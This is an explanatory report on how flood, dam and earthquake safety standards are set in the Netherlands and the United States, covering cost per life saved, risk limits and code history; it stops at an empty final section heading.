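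In most of the country, the economic standard depends mainly on property damage, but near Rotterdam the value placed on lives makes a real difference. In 14-3, Kind estimates 3,131 deaths in a single flood. At €7 million each, they come to almost €22 billion, out of total damage of €36 billion before growth to 2050. If only economic damage counted, the best standard there would relax from 1 in 13,700 to about 1 in 5,100. In the Betuwe, where more people can leave before a river flood arrives, the estimate is 344 deaths among a larger population. The standard there would relax only from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 2,300, and in Zutphen from 1 in 8,700 to 1 in 7,000.

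Kind added very little for aversion to catastrophe. He added a premium of 8% to material damage, because the average loss understates how much a household suffers when it loses its home. The 8% assumes that the government would compensate people for 75% of their losses, which no law obliges it to do. If it paid only half, the premium would be 41%. The premium covers household finances, and the analysis gives a death in a large flood the same value as a death in a small one.

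### The committee that wanted everything ten times stricter

While this work was under way, a second Delta Committee was advising the government on climate change and the coast. In 2008 it recommended making every flood standard at least ten times stricter, mainly because the population and economy had grown so much since the 1950s. By Eijgenraam's argument, this growth was a sound reason for stricter standards. But the committee had not compared the costs with the benefits, and the extra safety would have been worth far more in some places than in others.

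Kind estimated that the committee's plan would cost €11.5 billion, and found a case for stricter standards in only three regions: part of the area along the Rhine and Meuse, the southern part of Flevoland around the growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. The works there would cost €3.7 billion, which is €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. Eijgenraam and his colleagues estimate that these works would prevent about €10 billion of expected damage between 2017 and 2050.

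In the three regions, the benefits in the first year would be at least 5.5% of the investment, enough to cover the interest. In the other areas, where the team wanted to postpone the works, they would average 1%. Each €1 billion spent there would cost €55 million a year in interest and prevent €10 million a year in expected damage. If 30% of that damage is harm to people, and all of that harm is deaths valued at €7 million each, the works would save 0.43 lives a year. Subtracting the €7 million of other damage prevented leaves a net cost of €48 million a year, or roughly €110 million per life saved. This would fall as the expected damage grew, which is why the team advised postponing the works and not abandoning them.

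The government sided with the economists. In May 2012 the state secretary for infrastructure told parliament that a general tenfold tightening was unnecessary and that only the three regions needed stricter standards. The chairman of the second Delta Committee agreed in writing that November. The team that had argued for the cheaper plan reported the €7.8 billion, which is the difference between two estimates of future spending. Even so, the decision is unusually clear evidence that a government turned down extra protection after seeing what it would cost.

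### A limit on each person's risk

The plan with the lowest total cost leaves some people much safer than others. Eijgenraam argued that this is fair in one sense, because if every resident got the same sum to spend on their own dikes, the areas would rank in roughly the same order of safety. But he recognized that people might also want a guaranteed minimum level of safety. He wrote that cost-benefit analysis can't determine this minimum, so setting it is a purely political decision. He suggested the old river standard of 1 in 1,250 per year as a candidate.

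Parliament chose to limit a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 anywhere behind the primary flood defenses, after allowing for evacuation. This limit has applied since 2017. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter to parliament dated January 27, lists the grounds for a stricter standard: large economic damage, the possibility of many deaths at once, and the failure of infrastructure of national importance.

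The law turns these criteria into a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each segment of dike. The old standards had limited the chance that the water would exceed a design level. Flood defenses are now divided into 237 segments. Of these, 22 protect other defenses behind them, including the Afsluitdijk, the dam across the former Zuiderzee. The standards start at 1 in 100, and each step is roughly three times as strict as the last: 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The strictest, 1 in 1,000,000, applies to the dike beside the Borssele nuclear power plant.

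Each segment has a limit value and a signal value, the terms used in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2023). The limit value is the highest probability the law permits. The signal value is stricter, and a dike that no longer meets it needs a reinforcement plan while there is still time to build. The signal value therefore provides the lead time that Eijgenraam wanted.

Which criterion sets the standard depends partly on a resident's chance of dying if the area floods. Dividing 1 in 100,000 by that chance gives the highest probability of flooding that the personal limit allows. Kind's estimates of deaths and people affected give a rough average chance of dying for each area.

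| Area | Deaths per 1,000 people affected | Maximum under the personal limit | Economic optimum | Stricter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | 23 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 13,700 | Economic |
| 43, Betuwe | 1.5 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,700 | Economic |
| 50, Zutphen | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,700 | Economic |
| 31-1, eastern Zuid-Beveland, in Zeeland | 24 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 1,100 | Personal |

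The economic criterion is stricter where a flood would destroy a lot of property, often by a wide margin. The personal limit sets the standard in places like eastern Zuid-Beveland, where a flood would be deadly but there is little property behind long, expensive dikes. The averages understate how widely this limit matters, because the law also protects people in the deepest parts of a polder. The criterion for many deaths at once matters most where a single flood could kill thousands. In Kind's list, 14-3 and the Alblasserwaard, east of Rotterdam, have by far the highest expected deaths, at 3,131 and 2,536.

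### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The law requires a review of the standards every twelve years. In January 2025 the minister reported the results of the first review to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The great majority of the standards could stay unchanged, but 36 segments were candidates for change.

A decree of September 2025, published in Staatsblad (2025), also revised the standards for several segments from January 1, 2026. The standard for segment 210, for example, went from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500, according to Staatscourant (2025).

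The changes that the minister proposed in January 2026 are all relaxations:

| Segment | Current standard | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| 43-5 and 43-6, Betuwe, along the Waal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 15-3, along the Hollandsche IJssel | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1-1 and 1-2, Schiermonnikoog | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2-2, Ameland | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 3-1, Terschelling | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
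| 3-2, Terschelling | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 4-1, Vlieland | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 5-1, Texel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 5-2, Texel | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The proposed standard for the two Betuwe segments is close to the 1 in 2,700 that Kind calculated for the area as a whole. On the Wadden Islands, off the north coast, the ministry now expects more people to escape a flood in time and fewer to die. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the minister said that the protection of 1 in 100,000 was not changing, only the dike standards that follow from it. This is consistent with the arithmetic if the new estimates are right. Where the personal limit determines the standard, lowering the estimated chance of dying in a flood from 1% to 0.1% would change the standard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

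Money is part of the reason for the changes. The ministry's *Kamerbrief Waterveiligheid* (2026) estimates that reinforcing the country's dikes by 2050 will cost €14 billion to €23 billion. The minister argued that unnecessarily strict standards in one place take money from urgent work elsewhere. On Schiermonnikoog, the new standard would remove most of a planned reinforcement, and the islanders objected.

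According to the memo, the legal change was expected to take about 18 months. In a second *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), dated June 19, the minister kept the method but agreed to help the islands develop their own safety plans while the legal procedure continued. By the end of 2026, those plans should compare the cost of the alternatives with that of a stronger dike, so the minister can consider them before the new standards become law.

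## Dams: the probable maximum flood and limits on the risk to life

The Dutch calculate a separate flood probability for each segment of dike. The traditional American rule for the most dangerous dams instead uses the probable maximum flood (PMF), which is not assigned a probability. Since the 1990s, federal agencies have also set limits on the yearly chance that a dam fails and on the expected number of deaths. Both approaches are still in use, and the same dam can meet one standard but not the other.

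### Which dams must pass the largest flood

If a flood fills a reservoir faster than the dam can release the water, the water may run over the top and cut through the embankment. The spillway, a channel that carries surplus water past the dam, has to be large enough to prevent this. The federal emergency agency's guidance, *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (FEMA, 2013), sorts dams into three classes by how much harm a failure would add to that caused by the flood itself.

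| Hazard class | Probable result of a failure |
|---|---|
| High | At least one death |
| Significant | No deaths, but economic loss, environmental damage or disruption of essential services |
| Low | No deaths, and small losses that fall mainly on the dam's owner |

Under the traditional rule, a high-hazard dam must pass the full PMF. For lower-hazard dams, regulators often choose a flood with a set return period or a percentage of the PMF. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024).

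A dam's hazard class depends only on the consequences of failure, so a dam in perfect condition above a town is still high-hazard. New houses downstream can move a dam into the high-hazard class, and the owner may then have to pay for a larger spillway.

The high class is also very broad. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) notes that a dam whose failure would kill one or two people fell into the same class as one whose failure would kill several thousand. If both owners spend the same amount for the same drop in the chance of failure, the cost per life saved is thousands of times higher at the first dam. This was one reason engineers looked for rules that account for the number of deaths.

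For dams whose failure could kill people or do major damage, the federal guidelines of 1979 called for a design flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded. They did not name the PMF, but many engineers took this to mean the PMF. Many states adopted the criteria that the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) had used when it inspected the nation's dams between 1978 and 1981.

### How hydrologists construct the flood

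To estimate the probable maximum flood, hydrologists start with the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which is, in theory, the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration over an area of a given size, at a given place and time of year. They estimate the PMP from a catalog of the largest storms on record.

Many of those records come from improvised gauges. In July 1942, a storm dropped 780 millimeters of rain in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, which had no conventional rain gauges. Surveyors collected more than 400 measurements from containers left outside, including the mason jar that gave the record reading.

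The next step is to scale the storm up, because it might have happened when the air held even more water. Hydrologists multiply the observed rain by

maximum precipitable water at the storm's location ÷ precipitable water during the storm,

where precipitable water is the total water vapor in a column of air. Suppose a storm dropped 500 millimeters when the column held 50 millimeters of water, and the most it could hold there is 65. The factor is 1.3, and the scaled storm drops 650 millimeters.

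Hydrologists then move the storm to the dam's watershed, if they judge that the same kind of storm could occur there. Where mountains affect rainfall, they also multiply the storm's rainfall by the ratio of the 100-year rainfall at the new location to that at the old one. If the 100-year rainfall is 200 millimeters at the new location and 250 at the old one, the 650 millimeters become 520. After repeating this for the other storms that could have occurred over the watershed, they take the largest depths as the PMP.

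The last stage turns rain into a flood. USACE's *EP 1165-2-1* (1999) describes choosing the assumptions about snowmelt, water soaking into the ground and flow in the channels so that they produce the largest flood reasonably possible. The result is a hydrograph, a curve of the flow into the reservoir over time. Engineers route this flow through the reservoir in small time steps:

new storage = old storage + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step.

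As the reservoir rises, more water flows over the spillway. The dam passes if the water peaks below the crest by at least the required margin. The result depends partly on how full the reservoir is when the flood arrives, which the engineers must also assume.

The National Academies found weaknesses in most of these steps. Neither physical arguments nor statistics convincingly show that rainfall has an upper limit. Observations and models do not support the assumption that rain increases in proportion to the moisture in the air. Hydrologists use judgment to decide how far a storm could move, and this decision usually affects the PMP more than anything else. In much of the eastern United States, the PMP depends heavily on where they assume the Smethport storm could occur. Rainfall in real storms has already exceeded some PMP estimates.

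### Why this rule gives no cost per life saved

The traditional probable maximum flood rule does not show how much a larger spillway reduces the yearly chance of failure, so it cannot be used to calculate the cost per life saved. Rough assessments cited by the National Academies put the yearly chance of rainfall above current estimates of probable maximum precipitation between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

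A hypothetical dam stands above 100 people who would all die if it failed. The final extension of its spillway, which lets it pass the PMF, costs $1 million a year and makes an overflow ten times rarer. If the PMF has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the extension cuts the yearly risk of an overflow from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It then saves an expected 0.09 lives a year at $11 million each, which is below the American VSL. If the PMF has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, the extension saves an expected 0.00009 lives a year at $11 billion each, nearly 800 times the VSL.

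Critics of the rule object that it ignores risk and can divert money from more likely causes of failure. FEMA's guidance acknowledges that the rule is not meant to ensure that the last increment of spillway capacity is worth its cost. A larger spillway can even do harm, because it may release more water during smaller, more frequent floods.

Supporters value the rule because it is cautious, cheap to apply and easy to explain. They can also point out that the alternative requires probabilities for floods far rarer than any on record. Most state regulators still prefer fixed standards.

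Designing for a fraction of the PMF is a compromise that gives uneven protection, because the probability of a flood half the size of the PMF varies widely around the country. FEMA recommends that regulators stop using percentages of the PMF. It accepts other ways to justify a smaller design flood, such as a PMP study for the site. An owner can also identify the flood at which a dam failure would no longer make a significant difference downstream, since in a very large flood a small reservoir may add little to the water already covering the valley.

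### The plan to give the PMP a probability

The National Academies proposed redefining the probable maximum precipitation as the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded," for a specified climate period. The new definition drops the assumption that rainfall has an upper limit and allows the estimate to change with the climate.

In the short term, hydrologists would improve the current method with radar data, computer reconstructions of the great storms and an adjustment for climate change. Over the next decade, they would move to climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms. Many long simulations would provide the rare events missing from rainfall records, which cover only tens or hundreds of years. The models will have the most difficulty with short storms over small areas. This matters because half of the country's high-hazard dams have watersheds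 of less than 20 square kilometers.

The National Academies did not choose the probability. They warned that if every high-hazard dam were designed for a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, roughly two dams a year would be subject to catastrophic failure, which the public would probably not accept. Multiplying 16,000 dams by 1 in 10,000 gives 1.6 failures a year, assuming each dam can just pass the chosen flood and fails in anything larger. At 1 in 10 million, the same calculation gives one failure in about 600 years.

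The report recommended that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and FEMA's dam-safety program develop guidance on choosing the probability with other agencies and the states. It also warned that large changes in the estimates would cause major problems for dam owners and regulators, so it suggested calculating the probability of the improved conventional estimates and using it to guide the choice. If the agencies do this, they will partly be attaching a probability to a flood they already use, much as the Delta Commission did with its 5-meter water level.

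Congress had already set deadlines for follow-up. Under the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §8562*, NOAA has two years from the report to publish guidance and six years to update the country's PMP estimates, which it must then update at least every ten years. The report came out in June 2024, so the first two deadlines are mid-2026 and mid-2030. According to a conference abstract from ASDSO, the association of state dam-safety officials, NOAA's Physical Sciences Laboratory is responsible for the new methods. They are to replace the old federal rainfall reports nationwide.

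### Limits on failures and deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation adopted risk analysis as its main framework for dam-safety decisions around 1995. USACE and FERC later issued similar guidelines, drawing on those that the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) published in 2003. The American limits apply to a dam's total risk from floods, earthquakes, erosion and every other cause that analysts can identify.

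| | Bureau of Reclamation | USACE | FERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of death for the person most at risk | No separate limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Failures that could kill 1,000 or more | Threshold stays at 1 in 1 million a year | Special official review | Special review of benefits and risks |

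USACE's *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014) uses ANCOLD's limit for the person most at risk and an FN line adapted from ANCOLD's. On that line, the yearly chance of N or more deaths times N equals 0.001. The limit is therefore a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more, and 1 in 1 million for 1,000 or more.

The separate limit on expected deaths matters because a dam can fail in many ways, with different death tolls. Suppose a dam's risk lay exactly on the FN line from 10 deaths to 1,000, with a total failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Adding the yearly chances of at least one death, at least two deaths and so on gives about 0.0056 expected deaths a year, more than five times the limit, even though its risk never crosses the FN line.

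The Bureau of Reclamation defends the basic limit of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with ordinary mortality. In 2019 the average American had a 0.9% chance of dying from any cause, about 90 times the limit. But the average includes the elderly, so the comparison is less reassuring for a child.

The Bureau of Reclamation writes that dams that could cause mass casualties are "generally being held to a higher standard," because their failures must be rarer. But expected deaths stay the same along the sloping part of the line, which is relevant to a wider dispute over how steep FN limits should be. The Bureau stops tightening the threshold beyond 1,000 deaths. A dam with a 1 in 1 million annual chance of a failure that would kill 10,000 people has 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times what the guidelines allow for a dam that would kill 100.

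The Bureau of Reclamation argues that spending beyond this point brings too little benefit and could divert money from much riskier dams to very safe ones. It still sees a stronger case for practicable safety measures when more people could die.

These limits cover only the additional deaths that a dam failure would cause. People can also die when a dam works as intended, because operators must release large amounts of water in a big flood. FERC has no limit for that risk, but it asks owners to plot it on a separate graph.

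### How much is enough below the limit

USACE and FERC expect owners to reduce any risk above the limits regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a dam has special benefits to society. They base the limits on equity, meaning that everyone is entitled to a basic level of protection. Below the limits, the agencies consider efficiency, meaning the best use of limited resources, by applying ALARP, the test from British safety law.

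The limits are strict by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A dam at the limit has 0.001 expected deaths a year. At the current American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, removing that risk entirely is worth $14,200 a year. Over 50 years at a 3.5% discount rate, that benefit would justify a capital cost of about $330,000. A more expensive project must be justified by the property it protects or by a rule that allows spending more than the VSL per death prevented.

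ANCOLD's ALARP table provides such a rule. FERC restates it as the ratio of the cost per life saved to a VSL of about $10 million.

| Case for further work | Ratio just below the limit | Ratio at much lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Below 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| Strong | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Poor | 10 or more | 3 or more |

The gaps between "very strong" and "strong" are in FERC's version. The right-hand column applies when the risk is about a hundredth of the limit. The case for more work becomes poor at about $100 million per life saved when the risk is just below the limit, and at about $30 million when the risk is at that much lower level.

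The American agencies use this table loosely or not at all. FERC sets no maximum ratio but strongly recommends that owners calculate the ratio for each option. It does not accept an owner's lack of money as evidence that a risk is already ALARP, though it may allow more time for the work. USACE subtracts the economic losses avoided from the cost, then compares the cost per life with the current VSL. It considers the case for further work stronger when the cost per life is below the VSL than when it is at or above it.

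The Bureau of Reclamation has no cost table and instead looks for "practicable" measures, which it says may include "low-hanging fruit." Its example of a measure that is clearly out of proportion is rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. If the spillway cost $10 million and a failure would kill 1,000 people, rebuilding it would cost more than $4 billion per life saved, before subtracting averted damage.

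### A spillway upgrade

In a hypothetical example, a dam failure would kill 50 people and add $1 billion in economic losses. The dam would fail in any flood too large for its spillway, and the chance of such a flood is 1 in 10,000 each year. Counting only failures from floods, the expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year, five times the agencies' limit.

The owner can widen the spillway for $20 million, then widen it further for another $5 million. Instead of the second widening, the owner could install sirens that reduce the death toll from 50 to 10. The table spreads construction costs over 50 years at 3.5% and uses FERC's VSL of about $10 million.

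| Measure | Yearly chance of failure | Cost per year | Lives saved per year | Economic loss averted per year | Net cost per life | Ratio to VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First widening | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $853,000 | 0.0045 | $90,000 | $170 million | 17 |
| Second widening | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | $213,000 | 0.00045 | $9,000 | $450 million | 45 |
| Sirens after first widening | Stays at 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | 0.0004 | $0 | $25 million | 2.5 |

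The first widening would fail ANCOLD's cost test, but the owner has to reduce the risk anyway because the dam is above the limit. After that widening, expected deaths are half the limit, so the cost test applies. The case for the second widening is poor, and would be moderate only if the work cost less than about $1.3 million. The case for the sirens is moderate, and becomes strong with a VSL of $14.2 million, which lowers their ratio to 1.8.

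The traditional rule could lead to a different decision. If the PMF at this site has a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million, the owner must carry out both widenings, even though the second costs $450 million per life saved. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the existing spillway already passes the PMF and the owner doesn't have to do anything, even though expected deaths are five times the agencies' limit.

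The example also assumes that only floods can destroy the dam. Suppose seepage could erode the embankment from inside, with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of making the dam fail. That would add 0.0025 expected deaths a year, so the dam would stay above the limit however large its spillway was.

### Teton and Oroville

Teton Dam in Idaho, an earth dam built by the Bureau of Reclamation, collapsed on June 5, 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Water had flowed through cracked rock at one end of the dam and washed out the fine soil in the core. The resulting flood killed 11 people. A larger spillway would not have prevented the collapse, because there was no extreme flood beforehand. FEMA's guidance lists Teton among the disasters that led the government to carry out the national inspection program it had created in 1972.

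The Bureau of Reclamation's step-by-step analysis now covers this kind of erosion. Its model description of a failure begins with seepage through fractured bedrock and ends with the loss of the reservoir. The analysis can therefore include erosion in the total risk, which a test of flood capacity cannot do.

The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2019) cites the near failure of the spillway at Oroville Dam, in California, as one of the events that drew Congress's attention to dam safety. In February 2017, the concrete channel of the main spillway broke apart while carrying much less water than it was designed for. Water had probably entered through cracks and joints and lifted the slabs from below. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the reservoir rose until water went over the emergency spillway for the first time. The dam held, but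 the overflow eroded the hillside so quickly that officials ordered more than 180,000 people to leave.

Oroville's spillways were large enough according to routing calculations, but those calculations assume that the concrete and the rock beneath it will survive the flow. Risk analysis can include this kind of failure, but only if someone recognizes the weakness. The independent investigators blamed the dam's owner, its regulators and general industry practice for the failure to recognize it at Oroville.

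Flood capacity still matters despite these two accidents. FEMA's guidance lists the inability to pass floods safely among the most common causes of dam failure. In 2015, more than 50 dams burst in South Carolina after a storm dropped over 41 centimeters of rain in six hours, according to *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*, a news article on the National Academies' report. The two accidents support the critics' narrower point that an owner who spends the whole budget on an extreme flood may leave a more likely cause of failure unaddressed.

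### How far to trust the risk estimates

The risk estimates behind the guidelines are also weak, and FERC calls them "little more than index values." They depend on expert judgment about events, such as erosion inside a particular dam, for which there may be few useful statistics. The Bureau of Reclamation's usual method for estimating deaths draws on about 60 past floods, none of which involved the sudden flooding of a very large city. A tenfold error in either the probability or the death toll could put a dam on the wrong side of the limit.

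The agencies reply that estimates made consistently are still useful for comparing dams and deciding which to repair first. FERC warns against declaring a dam safe or unsafe from a number alone. Owners must also present a "safety case," a written argument that combines the estimate with evidence about the dam's design, condition and past performance. The Bureau of Reclamation can put off work on a dam whose risk exceeds its guidelines if there is a good case for waiting, or order work on one whose risk is below them. Using judgment alongside the estimates protects against false precision, but makes it harder to say what price the guidelines impose.

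Another weakness is that the Bureau of Reclamation assesses each reservoir separately, even when several threaten the same city. If two dams upstream each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and either failure would flood the city, the yearly chance of such a flood is about 1 in 5,000. Both dams could still meet the basic limit on the probability of failure, although they might exceed the limit on expected deaths.

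It is also unclear whose tolerance for risk the limits represent. FERC sees itself as acting on society's behalf but notes that too few American dam failures have killed people in recent years to show how much risk society tolerates.

FERC lets dam owners use either its engineering guidelines or its risk guidelines. It normally accepts full compliance with the engineering guidelines as proof of adequate long-term safety. It will generally also accept a higher risk than those standards would achieve if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets all the risk guidelines. USACE has moved further toward risk analysis. Its *ECB 2022-7* (2022) requires a risk-informed approach for every new dam and levee design, and for modifications and repairs.

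## Earthquake codes for new buildings

Like the federal dam agencies, the American Society of Civil Engineers sets a target for the chance of failure in its earthquake rules. For ordinary new buildings in most of the country, the target is a 1% chance of collapse over 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. It appears in ASCE 7, the society's standard for the loads that buildings must withstand, which states and cities adopt through the International Building Code.

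Most of the earthquake rules in ASCE 7 begin as proposals in FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures*, a model text that federal agencies and engineers revise every few years. Its first goal is to avoid deaths and serious injuries. Reducing repair costs is a goal only "where practicable," so a building can meet the code and still be beyond repair after a large earthquake.

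### From faults to a hazard curve

Engineers use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis to estimate how likely each level of shaking is at a site. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes the steps. Seismologists list the known faults in the region and wider zones where earthquakes may occur on unmapped faults. They estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size, using its past activity, its length and the rate at which strain builds up in the crust.

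They then predict the shaking at the site from each possible earthquake, using equations fitted mainly to past recordings. These equations give a wide range of shaking for each earthquake. In recordings of earthquakes of about magnitude 7, the peak acceleration 10 kilometers from the fault ran from 0.15 g to 1.0 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

The last step is to add up the sources. Suppose a site has two faults nearby. One produces a strong earthquake every 250 years on average, with a 10% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.5 g. The other produces a larger earthquake every 2,000 years, with a 60% chance of doing so. The yearly rate of shaking above 0.5 g is

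(1/250 × 0.10) + (1/2,000 × 0.60) = 0.0007,

or about once in 1,400 years. For 1.0 g, the two chances might be 1% and 20%, which gives a rate of about once in 7,000 years. Repeating the sum for many levels of shaking produces the hazard curve, which plots shaking against its annual exceedance probability.

From the 1970s, American engineers based their designs on the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. In 1997 the NEHRP Provisions moved to a 2% chance in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years. One influence was an earthquake in Armenia in December 1988 that brought down hundreds of buildings and killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. The committee behind the change explicitly aimed to prevent similar loss of life in an American city if a rare earthquake struck again, like those of 1811 and 1812 in the New Madrid zone near Memphis.

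### From shaking to collapse

Buildings at two sites with the same chance of strong shaking can have different chances of collapse. *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) shows how to calculate the difference. It assumes that a building designed to the code has a 10% chance of collapse under the shaking on the design map, a figure based partly on computer simulations. The level of shaking at which a building collapses is uncertain because earthquakes of similar strength move the ground differently and materials and workmanship vary. The paper describes this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution that has a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.8.

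The yearly chance of collapse is then

P(collapse) = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc,

where H(c) is the yearly chance that the shaking exceeds c, read from the hazard curve, and f(c) is the probability density for the building collapsing at c. An equivalent method is to multiply the yearly chance of each level of shaking by the chance of collapse at that level. The table does this for a hypothetical site where the mapped shaking has a return period of 2,500 years.

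| Shaking, as a multiple of the mapped level | Yearly chance, in a million | Chance of collapse | Yearly chance of collapse, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,100 | 4% | 44 |
| 1 to 2 | 330 | 20% | 66 |
| 2 to 4 | 62 | 50% | 31 |
| Above 4 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 160 |

The total risk is 1 in 6,250 a year, or 0.8% in 50 years. More than a third of it comes from shaking weaker than the mapped level, because weaker shaking is much more common.

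The risk of collapse therefore also depends on the shape of the hazard curve. Luco and his colleagues compared a site in the San Francisco Bay Area with one in Memphis. The shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years was similar for a short building, at 1.38 g in the Bay Area and 1.29 g in Memphis. But the chance that a building designed for that shaking would collapse within 50 years was 1.1% in the Bay Area and 0.7% in Memphis. The risk was higher in the Bay Area because moderately strong shaking, which also destroys some buildings, is more frequent there. To bring both sites to 1%, engineers would raise the design level to 1.44 g in the Bay Area and lower it to 1.04 g in Memphis. ASCE 7 adopted this approach in its 2010 edition.

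The 1% depends on the collapse curve as well as the hazard curve. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that the generic collapse curve may understate the risk where the tectonic setting differs greatly from the one used to develop the curve.

### Comparison with dikes and reactors

A 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of collapse is not directly comparable with the Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 on a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood, because some people survive a collapse. If one occupant in ten dies, someone who is always inside has a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, twice the Dutch limit. For structures at nuclear plants, a separate American standard can set a target failure probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, 20 times stricter than the target for an ordinary building.

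The target also applies to each building separately, although an earthquake shakes a whole city at once. In a city of 10,000 new buildings, the target allows an average of two collapses a year. Almost every year would have none, but an earthquake that reached the mapped level everywhere in the city could cause as many as 1,000. ASCE 7 has no equivalent of the FN limits that dam agencies use for accidents with many deaths.

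The code is stricter for buildings that hold many people or that a city needs after an earthquake. Engineers multiply the design forces by an importance factor, which STRUCTURE magazine's *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes* lists for each risk category. The collapse targets below are from the 2016 edition of ASCE 7, as reproduced by the engineering software company ideCAD.

| Type of building | Importance factor | Target chance of collapse under the mapped shaking |
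|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings | 1.00 | 10% |
| Buildings such as schools and large assembly halls | 1.25 | 5% |
| Essential buildings such as hospitals and fire stations | 1.50 | 2.5% |

The two sets of numbers are consistent. If a building's resistance to collapse rises in proportion to its design forces, and the standard deviation is 0.6 (a value Luco and his colleagues also tested), the factors of 1.25 and 1.5 give collapse chances of 4.9% and 2.5%.

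Even so, a hospital falls well short of the nuclear target. Where shaking twice as strong is four times rarer, a building that can withstand 1.5 times as much shaking is 2.25 times less likely to collapse, which lowers the chance of collapse from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 11,000. A hospital can also become unusable without collapsing, so FEMA (2020) added a target for the chance that an essential building stops functioning.

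### How committees arrived at 1%

Luco and his colleagues said they chose 1% as the target because it was a round number between their results for the Bay Area and Memphis, and because it was roughly the average collapse risk under the existing maps in the western United States.

In 1997 western engineers did not think it reasonable or economically justifiable to design for shaking with a return period of 2,000 years or more. The committee compromised by putting such shaking on the maps and letting engineers design for two-thirds of it. This kept the required strength in much of coastal California about the same, and engineers believed buildings had enough reserve strength to make up the difference. Some southeastern cities then refused to adopt the maps because they would have had to build for a lower risk than California did. The move to a uniform collapse risk was partly a response to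 their objections.

The Project 17 committee, which reviewed the rules between 2015 and 2018, discussed acceptable risk at length. Its chapter on the subject mentions the trade-off between protection and construction cost but contains no cost-benefit calculation.

One option was to design for shaking with a return period of about 1,250 years, which would have allowed a collapse risk of roughly 1.5% in 50 years nationwide. The committee rejected it because a large earthquake could then bring down many buildings in some eastern cities. In Charleston and New York, the earthquake that contributes most to the hazard would have had about a 50% chance of producing shaking above the mapped level for short buildings. The profession was divided. At a workshop in 2017, one group voted 17 to 0 to accept weaker design shaking in the mid-South and East, provided there was a rationale, and another voted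 18 to 0 against.

### The exception near active faults

The 1% target does not apply close to California's most active faults. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years, only one in ten of those earthquakes would cause shaking stronger than the level with a 2,500-year return period. The 1997 committee thought this level was too high to design for, so it capped the mapped shaking near such faults at a level that a large earthquake has a 16% chance of exceeding.

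The caps leave some buildings with a collapse risk of up to 9.45% in 50 years, or about 1 in 500 a year. *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses* (Cook, Liel and colleagues, 2019) found that caps lowered design values by up to 30% at the sites studied and raised expected earthquake losses by up to 40%.

Some members of Project 17 proposed replacing the caps with explicit risk targets that would rise gradually toward the fault. The committee refused to specify a higher risk for people living near it, and preferred to leave the risk as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process." Because the committee deliberately avoided choosing this risk, nobody can infer from it how much the committee would pay to save a life near a fault.

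### What the rules cost

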